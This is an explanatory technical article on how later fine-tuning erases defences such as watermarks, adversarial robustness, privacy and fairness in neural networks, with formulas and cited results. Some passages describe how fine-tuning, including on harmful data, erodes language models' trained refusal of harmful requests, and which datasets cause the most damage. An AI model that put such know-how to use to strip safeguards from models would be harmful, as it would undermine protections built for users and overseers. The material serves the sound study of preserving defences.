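# How a second fine-tuning step can erase an earlier defence in a neural network

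## Defences stored in a model's weights, and what fine-tuning does to them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. Its developers often want it to do more than answer correctly, such as withstand inputs doctored to fool it, carry a hidden proof of ownership, reveal little about the people in its training data, or make errors at similar rates for men and women. Researchers call techniques that provide these properties defences. Most defences change how a neural network is trained, and the resulting protection is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that also hold everything else it has learned. Anyone who later trains the network for another purpose changes those numbers and may weaken or remove the protection without noticing, even when the later training is itself a defence.

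### Training and fine-tuning

A neural network classifier takes an input x and gives each possible label a probability. The label with the highest probability is its answer. The weights, written θ, determine which inputs get which answers. Training starts from examples with known labels. A loss function turns each answer into a number, large when the network gave the correct label a low probability, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to bring that number down:

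θ ← θ − α · ∂C/∂θ

Here C is the average loss plus any penalty the developer adds. The gradient ∂C/∂θ points in the direction in which C rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers C, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. After many thousands of steps, the developer measures accuracy, the share of unseen test inputs that the network labels correctly. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, trained a small network on FMNIST, a benchmark of 60,000 greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing. The network labelled about 91% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

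Fine-tuning is training that starts from the weights of an already trained network instead of from random ones. People do it often because it needs less data and computing power than training from scratch. They can also choose how much of the network to update. A network is a stack of layers, in which the early ones turn pixels into features and the last one turns features into labels. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four procedures. One updates only the last layer, and another updates all layers. The other two first fill the last layer with random weights, as one would for a task with new labels, and then train either that layer alone or the whole network. The amount of data also varies. Adi and colleagues allowed as many examples and passes through the data as the original training had used, while Duddu and colleagues, in one of their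 procedures, fine-tuned the last layers on a random tenth of the training set.

### The defences and their metrics

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network err. On a photograph the change can be too slight for a person to see. Adversarial training means training on such inputs with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

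min over θ of the average, across examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, y the correct label, δ the change to the input, and S the set of permitted changes, such as those that shift no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner problem is the attack, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and brings δ back into S after each one. The outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked images. The metric is adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked test inputs that the network still labels correctly. A badly tuned attack finds few errors and makes a weak network look strong, so Duddu and colleagues ran several versions of a standard attack and reported the lowest accuracy.

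A backdoor watermark relies on a network's ability to memorise odd exceptions. The owner picks secret inputs, gives them labels nobody would guess, and mixes them into the training data. Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract images with random labels and added two to every training batch. Other owners stamp a small pattern, such as a white square, on some training images and give those images a fixed label. Watermark accuracy is the share of watermark inputs to which the network assigns the owner's labels.

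A network without the watermark can match the labels assigned to the secret inputs only by luck. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) give a binomial sum for the probability that random guesses among m classes produce no more than a given number of errors. With 100 secret inputs and ten classes, the probability of guessing at least half of the labels correctly is below one in 10²³. A watermark can therefore lose half its accuracy and still be strong evidence of ownership, so a fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean that the defence has failed.

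A dataset watermark marks training data so that any model trained on them also carries the mark. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, altered images imperceptibly so that the features of each class moved in a secret, random direction. A network trained on those images tends to align its weights for each class with that class's secret direction, which an unrelated network would rarely do by chance. The degree of alignment yields a p-value, the probability of a match at least that close if the network had not trained on marked data. Someone who cannot inspect the weights can compare losses instead. A lower loss on marked images than on their clean originals suggests that the network trained on the marked ones. Szyller and Asokan use this loss difference as their metric. The method requires control over the data but not over the training. If a rival takes the dataset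 and trains a new network from scratch, a dataset watermark should reveal that the data were used, while a model watermark should class the network as independent.

A fingerprint is an ownership test that uses traits the network already has, so it adds nothing to the model. Both Szyller and Asokan's experiments and those of Duddu and colleagues use a version called dataset inference. The owner measures how far the network's training examples lie from the boundaries between its classes, and compares those distances with the distances for examples the network never saw. The owner then checks whether a suspect model shows the same difference. The metric is again a p-value, and Duddu and colleagues accept a match below 0.05.

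Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the trained model. If two training sets differ in a single record, the probability that training produces a model in any given set of possible models can differ between them by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a lower value is stricter. DP-SGD achieves this limit by clipping each record's gradient to a maximum length and adding random noise before every update. At ε = 1.36, the value Duddu and colleagues reached on the clothing images, the factor is about 3.9. Epsilon is calculated from the noise, the clipping and the number of updates, whereas the other measures on this list come from running the model on test inputs, so epsilon describes a training procedure more than a behaviour.

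Group-fairness regularisation adds a penalty to C that grows as the network treats demographic groups more differently. One metric is the equalised-odds gap, which measures how much the probability of a given prediction differs between groups among people with the same true label. Duddu and colleagues used UTKFace, a set of face photographs. The task was to decide whether a person is under 30, and the sensitive attribute was sex. With a gap of zero, men and women under 30 would be equally likely to be labelled under 30, and so would men and women aged 30 or over.

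### Data, objective, finished model

Duddu and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act. Pre-training defences alter the data before any training begins (the term here doesn't refer to the pre-training of language models). In-training defences alter the objective C or the update rule. Post-training defences act on the finished model, mostly on its inputs or outputs.

| Defence | Stage | Metric | Without it | With it | Source of values |
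|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | In-training | Adversarial accuracy, clothing images | 7.96% | 76.59% | Duddu and colleagues |
| Backdoor watermark | Pre-training | Watermark accuracy, CIFAR-10 (ten classes of photographs) | 7.0% | 100% | Adi and colleagues |
| Dataset watermark | Pre-training | Loss difference, clothing images | About 0 expected | 0.191 | Szyller and Asokan |
| Fingerprint | Post-training | p-value | Model unchanged | Below 0.05 | Duddu and colleagues |
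| DP-SGD | In-training | Epsilon, clothing images | Infinite | 1.36 | Duddu and colleagues |
| Group-fairness regularisation | In-training | Equalised-odds gap, faces | 28.10 points | 10.89 points | Duddu and colleagues |

Adversarial training and DP-SGD each lowered the clothing classifier's ordinary accuracy by about four percentage points, and the fairness penalty lowered the face classifier's by between three and four. Adi and colleagues' watermark did not measurably reduce accuracy.

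The stage at which a defence is applied depends on its method rather than its goal, and some goals have a method at every stage. For example, an owner can put a watermark in the data, write it into the loss function, or leave the network alone and have the prediction service alter a small fraction of its answers (0.2% in Duddu and colleagues' set-up). Anyone who trains a copy on those answers then copies the watermark too.

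The stage at which a defence is applied also doesn't determine where it is stored afterwards. A backdoor watermark starts out in the training data, but after training it is stored in the weights, as are the effects of adversarial training or a fairness penalty. These are the defences that fine-tuning can erase. A filter that screens inputs before they reach the network is outside the weights, so fine-tuning leaves it intact, though it may work less well with the altered network. Pruning is harder to classify because it counts as a post-training defence but deletes weights.

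### D1, then D2

A company might train an image classifier, watermark it by teaching it chosen labels for 100 secret images, and license the model. A client who worries about doctored inputs then puts the licensed copy through adversarial training, finds its ordinary and adversarial accuracy satisfactory, and deploys it. The client does not have the secret images and may not know that they exist, and the client's training objective does not reward the network for keeping their labels. If the training has removed the watermark, the company will find out only when it tries to use the watermark to prove ownership.

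Szyller and Asokan expect such divided interests to become more common, as separate parties gather data, supply the training platform, deploy the model and use it. They think a supplier whose mark is incompatible with certain kinds of training should tell customers in advance.

In this case, the watermark is the first defence (D1) and the adversarial training is the second step (D2). In general, D2 can be any later training, whether or not it is a defence. In *Defenses at Odds*, a study of language models, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) write such a sequence as D1 → D2. They call the model M0 before either step, M1 after D1, and M2 after D2. Applying the adversarial training before the watermark can give a different result.

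Showing that D2 erased D1 requires D1's metric at all three points. Suppose the client's model ends with a watermark accuracy of 10%. Adi and colleagues' unmarked ten-class network scored 7% by chance, so the measurement at M0 is needed to show that almost none of the watermark is left. The measurement at M1 is needed to show that the model had the watermark before D2, because a low final score could equally mean that D1 never embedded it.

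Erasure requires a version of the network that has D1 alone, which is M1. When a developer trains a network for both defences in the same run, no such version exists. A low D1 score at the end of that run shows that the two defences work poorly together, but not that one removed the other, because there was no established protection to remove.

Meng and colleagues combine the three measurements into a relative regression rate. Let S be the risk that D1 is meant to reduce, with higher values worse:

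relative regression rate = (S(M2) − S(M1)) / (S(M0) − S(M1))

The rate divides what D2 undid by what D1 achieved. For a watermark, S can be the share of secret inputs that do not get the owner's label. If D1 lowers that share from 93% to 0% and fine-tuning then raises it to 40%, the rate is 40/93, or 0.43. A rate of 1 means that S has returned to its original value, and a negative rate means that D2 strengthened the first defence. The rate is meaningless when D1 achieved nothing, and when D1 achieved very little, a trivial change can produce a large rate. Reports should therefore give the underlying scores alongside the rate.

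The comparison also has to test every version in the same way, as Meng and colleagues do by scoring all three on the same evaluation set. For adversarial accuracy, that means using the same test images and running an equally strong attack anew against each version, because the changes the attack makes to the images depend on the model's weights. Ordinary accuracy should be recorded too, to show whether the model still works. Adi and colleagues remark that setting every weight to zero removes a watermark completely but also destroys the model.

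Someone still has to decide how large a loss counts. Szyller and Asokan set the threshold at 30 percentage points for watermark accuracy and 10 for adversarial accuracy, and they say that acceptable limits depend on the application. Epsilon does not fit this scheme neatly because it comes from the training procedure. A second step that does not use the private records leaves epsilon unchanged, however much the weights change.

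### Where the term "catastrophic forgetting" comes from

A sharp loss of this kind is usually called catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference, and the name is older than any of these defences. In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen published *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, "connectionist" being the term then used for neural networks. In their best-known experiment, described in French's *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), they trained a network until it knew all 17 single-digit additions involving a one, and then trained it on the 17 involving a two. Within five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but they do so gradually, which is why the network's forgetting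 was called catastrophic.

French notes that some networks that had apparently forgotten everything could relearn the old material very quickly, which suggests that part of it had not been erased from the weights. Later work found that forgetting was sometimes more complete. Testing only the network's answers does not show which kind of forgetting has occurred.

In *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) tested five families of remedies on harder classification tasks, including 200 bird species and 100 kinds of sound. Methods that worked on handwritten digits did much worse on these tasks, and the researchers concluded that catastrophic forgetting remained unsolved. Duddu and colleagues, citing this study in support, extended the term to cases where a new defence overrides the changes made by an earlier one. The study is good evidence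 that networks forget what they were taught to classify, but none of its experiments tested whether a defence survives further training.

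## How a weight update removes a property the new objective does not measure

Later training can damage what a network learned first, such as bird species or a watermark, only by changing the weights. The damage is therefore a function of that change.

Let θ1 stand for the weights of M1, the model that has only the first defence, and let d be the change that the second step makes, so that M2 has the weights θ1 + d. Let L1 be a loss that is low when D1 works. For a backdoor watermark, L1 is the average loss on the secret inputs with the owner's labels, and for adversarial training it is the average loss on attacked images. When d is small, a Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a smooth function near a known point, gives the rise in L1:

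L1(θ1 + d) − L1(θ1) ≈ gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient of L1 at θ1, its slope for each weight. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of L1, or how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. The second step's loss, L2, does not appear in the formula and affects the outcome only through d, so the second step can reach a very low L2 at almost any value of L1.

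### Slope and curvature

Training normally ends where the loss has stopped falling, so the gradient there is close to zero and the first term nearly vanishes whatever d is. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) therefore dropped the first term in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* and showed that the second is at most ½λ‖d‖², where λ is the largest curvature in any direction and ‖d‖ is the distance the weights travel. They then trained networks on two tasks with scrambled handwritten digits, using settings that favour either low or high curvature. Forgetting of the first task was lowest when both tasks used the low-curvature settings. It was about three times as high when only the second task used the high-curvature settings, eight times when only the first did, and twelve times when both did.

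Some defences do not meet the condition that g is zero. A fairness penalty, for example, is added to the task loss, and at the end of training only the gradient of the sum is zero. The gradients of the task loss and the penalty can still be equal and opposite. If the second fine-tuning step then uses the task loss alone, updates that reduce it increase the penalty, so the first term does damage from the first update. A watermark that the network has memorised almost perfectly does not have this weakness, because its loss is near its minimum of zero, where the gradient is very small.

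The expansion is an approximation, and fine-tuning may move the weights too far for it. Watts, Li and colleagues tested it in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), using language models with 60 million weights fine-tuned on computer code. They put each run's actual d into the curvature term and compared the result with the measured loss on the original training text. The formula was close at low fine-tuning learning rates and usually overestimated the damage at higher ones, so it works as a rough upper limit. Peng, Zhang and colleagues found in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) that the curvature term tracked the early rise in the old loss, while the slope term captured little of it and sometimes predicted an improvement.

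Changing the curvature also appears to change how much a model forgets. Watts and colleagues pretrained some models with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights at which the loss stays low when they are changed slightly. After fine-tuning to the same loss on code, those models had forgotten 80% less than models pretrained in the standard way. At a billion weights, the method reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics but did not reduce it after fine-tuning on music.

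Protective training can leave a network at a point where the loss curves especially sharply. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on a safety task and a general question-answering task, in both orders. Accuracy on questions that test for social bias fell by 43 percentage points after training on school science, while accuracy on school science fell by one point in the reverse order. Training on two of the three safety tasks ended at markedly higher curvature than training on the general tasks, and curvature after the first task accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting.

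D1's metric, watermark accuracy, can stay at 100% while L1 rises, because the network gives a secret image the owner's label as long as that label is the most probable one. Accuracy can then drop within a short stretch of training.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights, a and b, and that

L1 = 0.5[4(a − 1)² + 0.1(b − 1)²]

L2 = 0.5(a² + b²)

After D1 the weights are at (1, 1), where L1 and its gradient are both zero. The curvature of L1 is 4 along a and 0.1 along b. The second step minimises L2, whose gradient is (a, b), so both weights shrink at the same rate until they reach (0, 0). By then L2 has fallen from 1 to 0, and L1 has risen from 0 to 2.05. Weight a accounts for 2.00 of that rise and weight b for 0.05.

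The two weights contribute equally to the improvement in L2, so the second step's loss gives no way to tell which weight's change raises L1 more. The damage is also easy to miss early on. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update takes both weights to 0.9, which lowers L2 by 19% but raises L1 to only 0.02, one hundredth of its final value.

The damage from several later steps does not simply add up either. If another round of training moved a by the same amount, from 0 to −1, its share of L1 would rise from 2 to 8. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) gives the general form, where each new update adds its own curvature term plus a cross term with all the updates before it. The cross term can be negative, and the new update then repairs part of the earlier damage.

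### Learning rate, steps and layers

Each update is the learning rate times a gradient, and d is the sum of the updates. In the example, ten steps at a rate of 0.1 give L1 = 0.87 and L2 = 0.12, and a hundred steps at 0.01 give almost the same values, 0.82 and 0.13. After only ten steps at 0.01, L1 is 0.02 but L2 is still 0.82, so the lower rate protects D1 only because the second fine-tuning step is unfinished.

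A real network can reach a good L2 in many more ways, some of which preserve more of its earlier training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small language models on English and then fine-tuned them to a fixed loss on Spanish. Lower learning rates needed proportionally more steps, as in the example, but they also caused less forgetting of English, although the benefit shrank with each further reduction. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), a model with seven billion weights was trained to use software tools under two settings. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities.

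How much a lower learning rate reduces new learning depends on what the model has to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.3 points on bar-exam questions when Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most two points in earlier abilities, and 23.3 points at a setting that lost 9.9. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught models facts about invented authors, which no model could have known beforehand. Accuracy was 65.8% with a small fixed rate and 83.5% with the standard procedure.

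Prashant and colleagues also proved that the forgetting in one step is at most roughly a constant times the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. Their proof does not assume that the model starts at an optimum of the old task, so the limit also covers the slope term. The limit is highest at the start of fine-tuning, when the training loss is high. A schedule that took small steps while the loss was high and larger steps later reached 83.3% on the invented authors with no average decline in earlier abilities, whereas the standard procedure reduced those abilities by 9.6 points.

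*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the learning rate affects which abilities degrade as well as how much, and that these effects vary by model and task. Its experiments do not support any universally safe rate. A developer who finds that ordinary accuracy has survived at a given rate therefore can't assume that a watermark has survived too.

The choice of layers matters because a frozen weight's entry in d is zero. In the example, training only b ends at (1, 0), and training only a ends at (0, 1). Both halve L2 and move the weights the same distance, but L1 is 0.05 in the first case and 2 in the second. Freezing most of a network is therefore safe only if D1's sharp directions lie in the frozen part. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning of safety-trained language models concentrated curvature in late layers. This is a reason for caution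 about updating only the last layers of a network, which is common practice.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, limits the form of the weight update d but does not steer it away from sharp directions. LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning in Marek and colleagues' test on mathematical text, but it forgot somewhat less in Prashant and colleagues' test on invented authors, 7.4 points against 9.6 on one model.

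### The direction of the update

A large network has few sharp directions and very many flat ones, so if d pointed in a random direction, it would be almost perpendicular to the sharp ones and do little harm. Mirzadeh and colleagues assumed something close to this when they argued that their upper limit would usually be loose. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed that the expected damage from a random update of length η is η²/2 times the curvature averaged over all directions, which is tiny when most directions are flat.

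Actual updates are far from random. Peng and colleagues measured how much of the second task's update lay along each direction of curvature of the first task's loss. Nearly 10% of it lay along the 0.06% of directions with the sharpest curvature, which made forgetting about a thousand times worse than a random change of the same length would have. This happened even when the first task was labelling photographs and the second was judging the sentiment of sentences, so using dissimilar data does not prevent the forgetting.

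Their explanation is that training on the first task leaves weight matrices that pass signals mainly through a few channels. The first task's loss is sharp along those channels, and the new task's gradients flow through the same ones, so the update changes the network where the first task is most sensitive. They proved this for simplified networks without non-linear steps between layers, and found that the effect appears once such a network has more than one layer.

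Springer and colleagues studied language models trained to refuse harmful requests, which is closer to a defence than general knowledge is. They describe two ways that training on a new task can move the weights along the sharp directions. If the first gradients of the new task already point partly along these directions, the displacement grows in proportion to training time t, and the damage grows as t². If the first gradients avoid them, the curvature of the new loss can still bend the path towards them. The displacement then grows as t² and the damage as t⁴, so doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by sixteen instead of four. The proof covers only the early part of training and assumes that the bending occurs. Their main experiments tested the number of sharp directions and how much the updates overlap with them, but did not test the fourth-power law directly.

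### What has predicted forgetting

If the expansion is right, distance alone should predict forgetting poorly, and weighting it by curvature should improve the prediction. Several groups have compared such measures across many fine-tuning runs. *MixSD* (2026) did so for language models of three sizes that had learned new facts, with about 40 saved versions of each. It measured sensitivity with the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability, which approximates curvature and takes much less computation.

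In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) started with a small classifier that had learned handwritten digits and the clothing images of FMNIST. They fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured what it forgot about clothing. One candidate predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models' output probabilities on the new task's inputs. It measures how far those probabilities have moved and doesn't use the weights.

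| Quantity measured | Setting | Link with forgetting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance moved by the weights | Language models, three sizes | r = 0.34, 0.02, 0.10 | *MixSD* |
| Concentration of the update in sensitive directions | Same models | r = 0.56, 0.82, 0.57 | *MixSD* |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | Small image classifier | R² = 0.34 | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| Weight change weighted by Fisher information | Same classifier | R² = 0.58 | Shenfeld and colleagues |
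| KL divergence on the new task | Same classifier | R² = 0.96 | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| KL divergence on the new task | Language models | R² = 0.71 | Shenfeld and colleagues |

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains. Raw distance predicts forgetting poorly in both studies. Joshi and colleagues also found that none of the three distance measures they tracked during training separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that did not. Weighting distance by sensitivity improves the prediction but leaves much of the variation unexplained. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, it did no better than the spectral norm, which measures the largest stretch in the weight change and uses no information about the old task.

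KL divergence looks like the best predictor of forgetting in the original experiments, but the evidence from elsewhere is weaker. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), higher divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less on another, though each correlation was based on only six models. Measuring divergence on ordinary data can also miss the loss of a defence. A client who fine-tunes a watermarked classifier can compute the divergence on their own images, but the watermark depends on the classifier's answers to secret images, which can change while its answers to ordinary images stay the same.

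Springer and colleagues tested a curvature-weighted score on the refusal of harmful requests. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for explicitly harmful data, and for bad medical and financial advice, than for most harmless datasets. It missed one set of ordinary instructions that also damaged safety, and it showed no clear relation to harm when they used LoRA. Developers can compute the score only from the finished update, so they can use it as a warning before a safety test but not before training.

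Measurements taken before the second step can also predict some of the forgetting. Ung and colleagues' curvature measure is one example, but it can't explain why different second tasks damage the same model by different amounts. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) raises this objection to Mirzadeh and colleagues' account and shows that a single gradient step on the new task gives some information about how much the network will forget. None of these studies measured watermark accuracy or adversarial accuracy, so applying their rankings to those defences is reasonable but untested.

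### Four causes of a weaker first defence

The expansion describes how much L1 rises, but a given rise can have different causes, and they call for different responses.

| Cause | What happens | Observation that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | L2 has no stake in D1, and training happens to move weights that D1 needs | Adding D1's examples to the second step preserves D1 at little cost to D2 |
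| Opposition | D2 works by removing the behaviour that D1 relies on | D1 weakens as D2 grows stronger, and unrelated fine-tuning of similar size does much less harm |
| Incompatibility | No single set of weights in this network serves both | Training for both from the start also fails, however one weights them, and a larger network may help |
| Voided guarantee | The second step breaks a condition of D1's proof | Behaviour may not change, but the training record no longer meets the proof's conditions |

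A small change to the two-weight example shows the difference between drift and incompatibility. The original L2 has its only minimum at (0, 0), so no weights minimise both losses. If we replace it with L2 = 0.5(a + b)², it is zero wherever a and b cancel out. Gradient descent from (1, 1) still goes to (0, 0), and L1 still rises to 2.05. But L2 is also zero at (1, −1), where L1 is only 0.2. Gradient descent doesn't reach that point because it is further from (1, 1) and L2 is no lower there than at (0, 0). The rise in L1 is therefore due to drift, and a penalty on changing the weight a can correct most of it.

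Marek and colleagues ran a comparable test on language models, fine-tuning them on Spanish while penalising any change in their predictions on English. A model that had trained on 20 word fragments per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English, so its forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning had been drift that learning Spanish did not require. A model of the same kind that had trained on 17,000 fragments per weight had little spare capacity, and it got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. With the same penalty, larger models forgot less.

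Conflicting gradients of L1 and L2 are a poor test for opposition, because drift produces them too. In the original example, L1 has no gradient at the start, but after one step to (0.9, 0.9) its gradient is (−0.4, −0.01) while that of L2 is (0.9, 0.9). Lowering one now raises the other, although L2 contains nothing aimed at D1. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that training examples with conflicting gradients were enough to destroy a language model's safety training, but that it could also be destroyed without them.

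A more informative test uses control runs, which fine-tune copies of M1 on several unrelated objectives, moving the weights about as far as D2 does, and compares the damage. Several controls are needed because the damage depends so much on the direction in which the weights move. If D2 does far more damage than any control, and the damage grows as D2 becomes more effective, opposition is the more likely cause. Duddu and colleagues similarly distinguish second defences that suppress a weakness the first defence depends on from those that only override its changes. One such weakness is the memorising of odd exceptions, which backdoor watermarks rely on.

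A second way to check for opposition is to move D1 to a behaviour that D2 leaves alone. Duddu and colleagues cite earlier work in which watermarks made from adversarial examples could coexist with adversarial training, as long as the watermark's changes to the images were larger than those the training covered. Drift would give no particular reason for that threshold to matter.

Fine-tuning on adversarial examples need not destroy what a network learned before, so the kind of data in the second step does not by itself determine whether an earlier property is lost. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned image classifiers on adversarial examples close to their training images and found little loss of test accuracy. The thesis attributes this to changes that stay near the boundaries between classes. Test accuracy is not a defence, however, so this result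 does not show that a defence would survive the same training.

The expansion does not cover the loss of a formal guarantee, because a guarantee can be lost without any rise in L1. If a developer trains a model with DP-SGD and later fine-tunes it on the same private records without added noise, the original epsilon no longer applies to the resulting model, even if every attack on it performs as before. The only way to tell whether the guarantee still holds is to check which records the second step used and how it used them.

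## Defences that conflict even when trained together

Two defences trained in the same run can weaken each other, even though neither was established beforehand. Szyller and Asokan ran many such experiments, which show which pairs are hard to combine even when nobody fine-tunes a finished model. This makes the experiments more useful as a control than as evidence of forgetting between defences, which is how later work cites them.

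### Six pairs on three datasets

Szyller and Asokan combined each of three ownership checks with each of two other defences, DP-SGD and adversarial training. The ownership checks were a backdoor watermark, the dataset watermark from *Radioactive data*, and dataset inference, the fingerprint that compares distances to class boundaries. They tested all six pairs on MNIST (handwritten digits), FMNIST and CIFAR-10, using a small four-layer network for the first two datasets and a deeper one, ResNet20, for CIFAR-10. They repeated the training five times for each single defence and ten times for each pair. Including the searches described below, they trained over 1,000 models.

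The backdoor watermark required each classifier to memorise 100 randomly labelled images from a different dataset: clothing for the digit classifier, digits for the clothing classifier, and traffic signs for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The dataset watermark altered 10% of the training images. DP-SGD used ε = 3. Adversarial training limited how much the attack could change an image (the perturbation budget) to 0.25 on the two greyscale datasets and 10/255 on CIFAR-10. In the main experiments, the marked images were trained on in the same way as the others, so DP-SGD clipped their gradients too.

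Szyller and Asokan counted a pair of defences as conflicting if any measure worsened beyond its limit. They allowed drops of up to 30 percentage points in watermark accuracy and 10 points each in adversarial and ordinary accuracy. Dataset inference failed if its p-value rose above 0.001, and the dataset watermark failed if its loss difference fell below 0.01. For each measure, they first tested whether the pair differed from the single defence. If it did, they tested whether they could show that the difference was within the limit.

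| Pair | Measure | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark, DP-SGD | Watermark accuracy | 97% → 36% | 99% → 30% | 97% → 12% | Yes |
| Dataset watermark, DP-SGD | Loss difference | 0.284 → 0.091 | 0.191 → 0.11 | 0.202 → 0.19 | No |
| Dataset inference, DP-SGD | p-value | Below 10⁻³⁰ | Below 10⁻³⁰ | Below 10⁻³⁰ | No |
| Backdoor watermark, adversarial training | Watermark accuracy | 97% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 97% → 97% | |
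| | Adversarial accuracy | 95% → 88% | 69% → 51% | 82% → 65% | Yes |
| Dataset watermark, adversarial training | Loss difference | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 | Yes |
| | Adversarial accuracy | 95% → 95% | 69% → 69% | 82% → 81% | |
| Dataset inference, adversarial training | p-value | Below 10⁻³⁰ | Below 10⁻³⁰ | Below 10⁻³⁰ | No |

The first figure in each cell is for the defence alone and the second is for the pair. For dataset inference with adversarial training, Szyller and Asokan report only that adversarial accuracy stayed high, without giving figures. The table has no row for privacy because ε was fixed at 3, so only the ownership check or ordinary accuracy could get worse in the pairs with DP-SGD.

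### Why DP-SGD blocks one watermark and not the other

A network can learn a hundred randomly labelled traffic signs only by memorising each one, because nothing else in the data supports those labels. Memorising them requires large gradients from a few unusual images, which the clipping and noise in DP-SGD are designed to prevent.

The dataset watermark also depends on unusual information in the training data, and Szyller and Asokan had expected DP-SGD to suppress it too. They attribute its survival to the combined effect of the marked images. On CIFAR-10, 10% of the training set is 5,000 images, and these change the network in a few shared directions. Clipping reduces each image's effect on the network, but the effects still add up. Duddu and colleagues suggest that the watermark also survives because the marked images look much like the rest of the data, so DP-SGD does not suppress them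 as outliers.

The two verdicts differ less than they appear to, because they use different kinds of threshold. The dataset watermark passes as long as the owner can still detect it, and on MNIST it passed after losing two thirds of its strength. The backdoor watermark fails if it drops by 30 points, even if the owner can still detect it. By Szyller and Asokan's binomial formula, random guessing among ten classes would match at least 36 of 100 secret labels about three times in a trillion, and at least 30 about twice in a hundred million. An owner could therefore still make a strong case on MNIST and FMNIST, though with far less margin if someone later tried to remove the watermark. On CIFAR-10 the watermark is gone, since guessing would match at least 12 labels about 30% of the time.

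The CIFAR-10 result is poor evidence about private models that work well. With DP-SGD alone, the network labelled only 38% of ordinary test images correctly, against 92% with no defence. A network that has learned so little about its main task may fail to learn a watermark for the same reason, which could explain the fall to 12%. Szyller and Asokan chose ResNet20 because it could support all three ownership checks, and they acknowledge that other private training methods reach higher accuracy. The private classifiers for digits and clothing reached 98% and 86%, so their results are more informative.

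### Why adversarial training spares the watermark and loses robustness

Szyller and Asokan suspected that adversarial training would make the backdoor watermark harder to embed, and that the watermark images might make adversarial examples easier to find. Only the second concern proved right. Watermark accuracy stayed at 97% or more on every dataset, while adversarial accuracy fell by 18 points on FMNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10. The FMNIST figure varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points compared with one for CIFAR-10.

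They called the result surprising because they had picked watermark images that look nothing like the training data. They conjectured that the network nevertheless represents the two kinds of image in similar ways. If so, training on a traffic sign labelled "frog" would create a small region close to ordinary photographs where the network gives the wrong answer, and an attack would need only a slight change to push a photograph into it. They did not test this explanation directly.

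Work on malicious backdoors helps explain why the watermark itself survived. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu put a small stamp on 5% of the training images, all from one class and with their labels unchanged. They then measured how often the stamp made the network assign that class to other images. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised this rate from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST. They argue that adversarial training makes a network ignore faint, fragile patterns and rely on conspicuous ones, such as a stamp that always appears with the same label. Szyller and Asokan's watermark used whole foreign images with random labels instead of stamps, so this explanation may not fully apply to it.

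Adversarial training does not strengthen every backdoor. Gao, Wu and colleagues found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* that the outcome depends on the type and size of the perturbations used in training. A result for one watermark and one perturbation size therefore may not hold for all watermarks.

Adversarial training destroyed the dataset watermark but, unlike the other watermark, this one did not reduce robustness. The dataset watermark's marks are faint changes that an optimiser finds in much the same way as an attack finds adversarial examples. Adversarial training replaces every training image, marked or not, with an attacked version. Afterwards, the loss difference that the owner tests for was almost zero.

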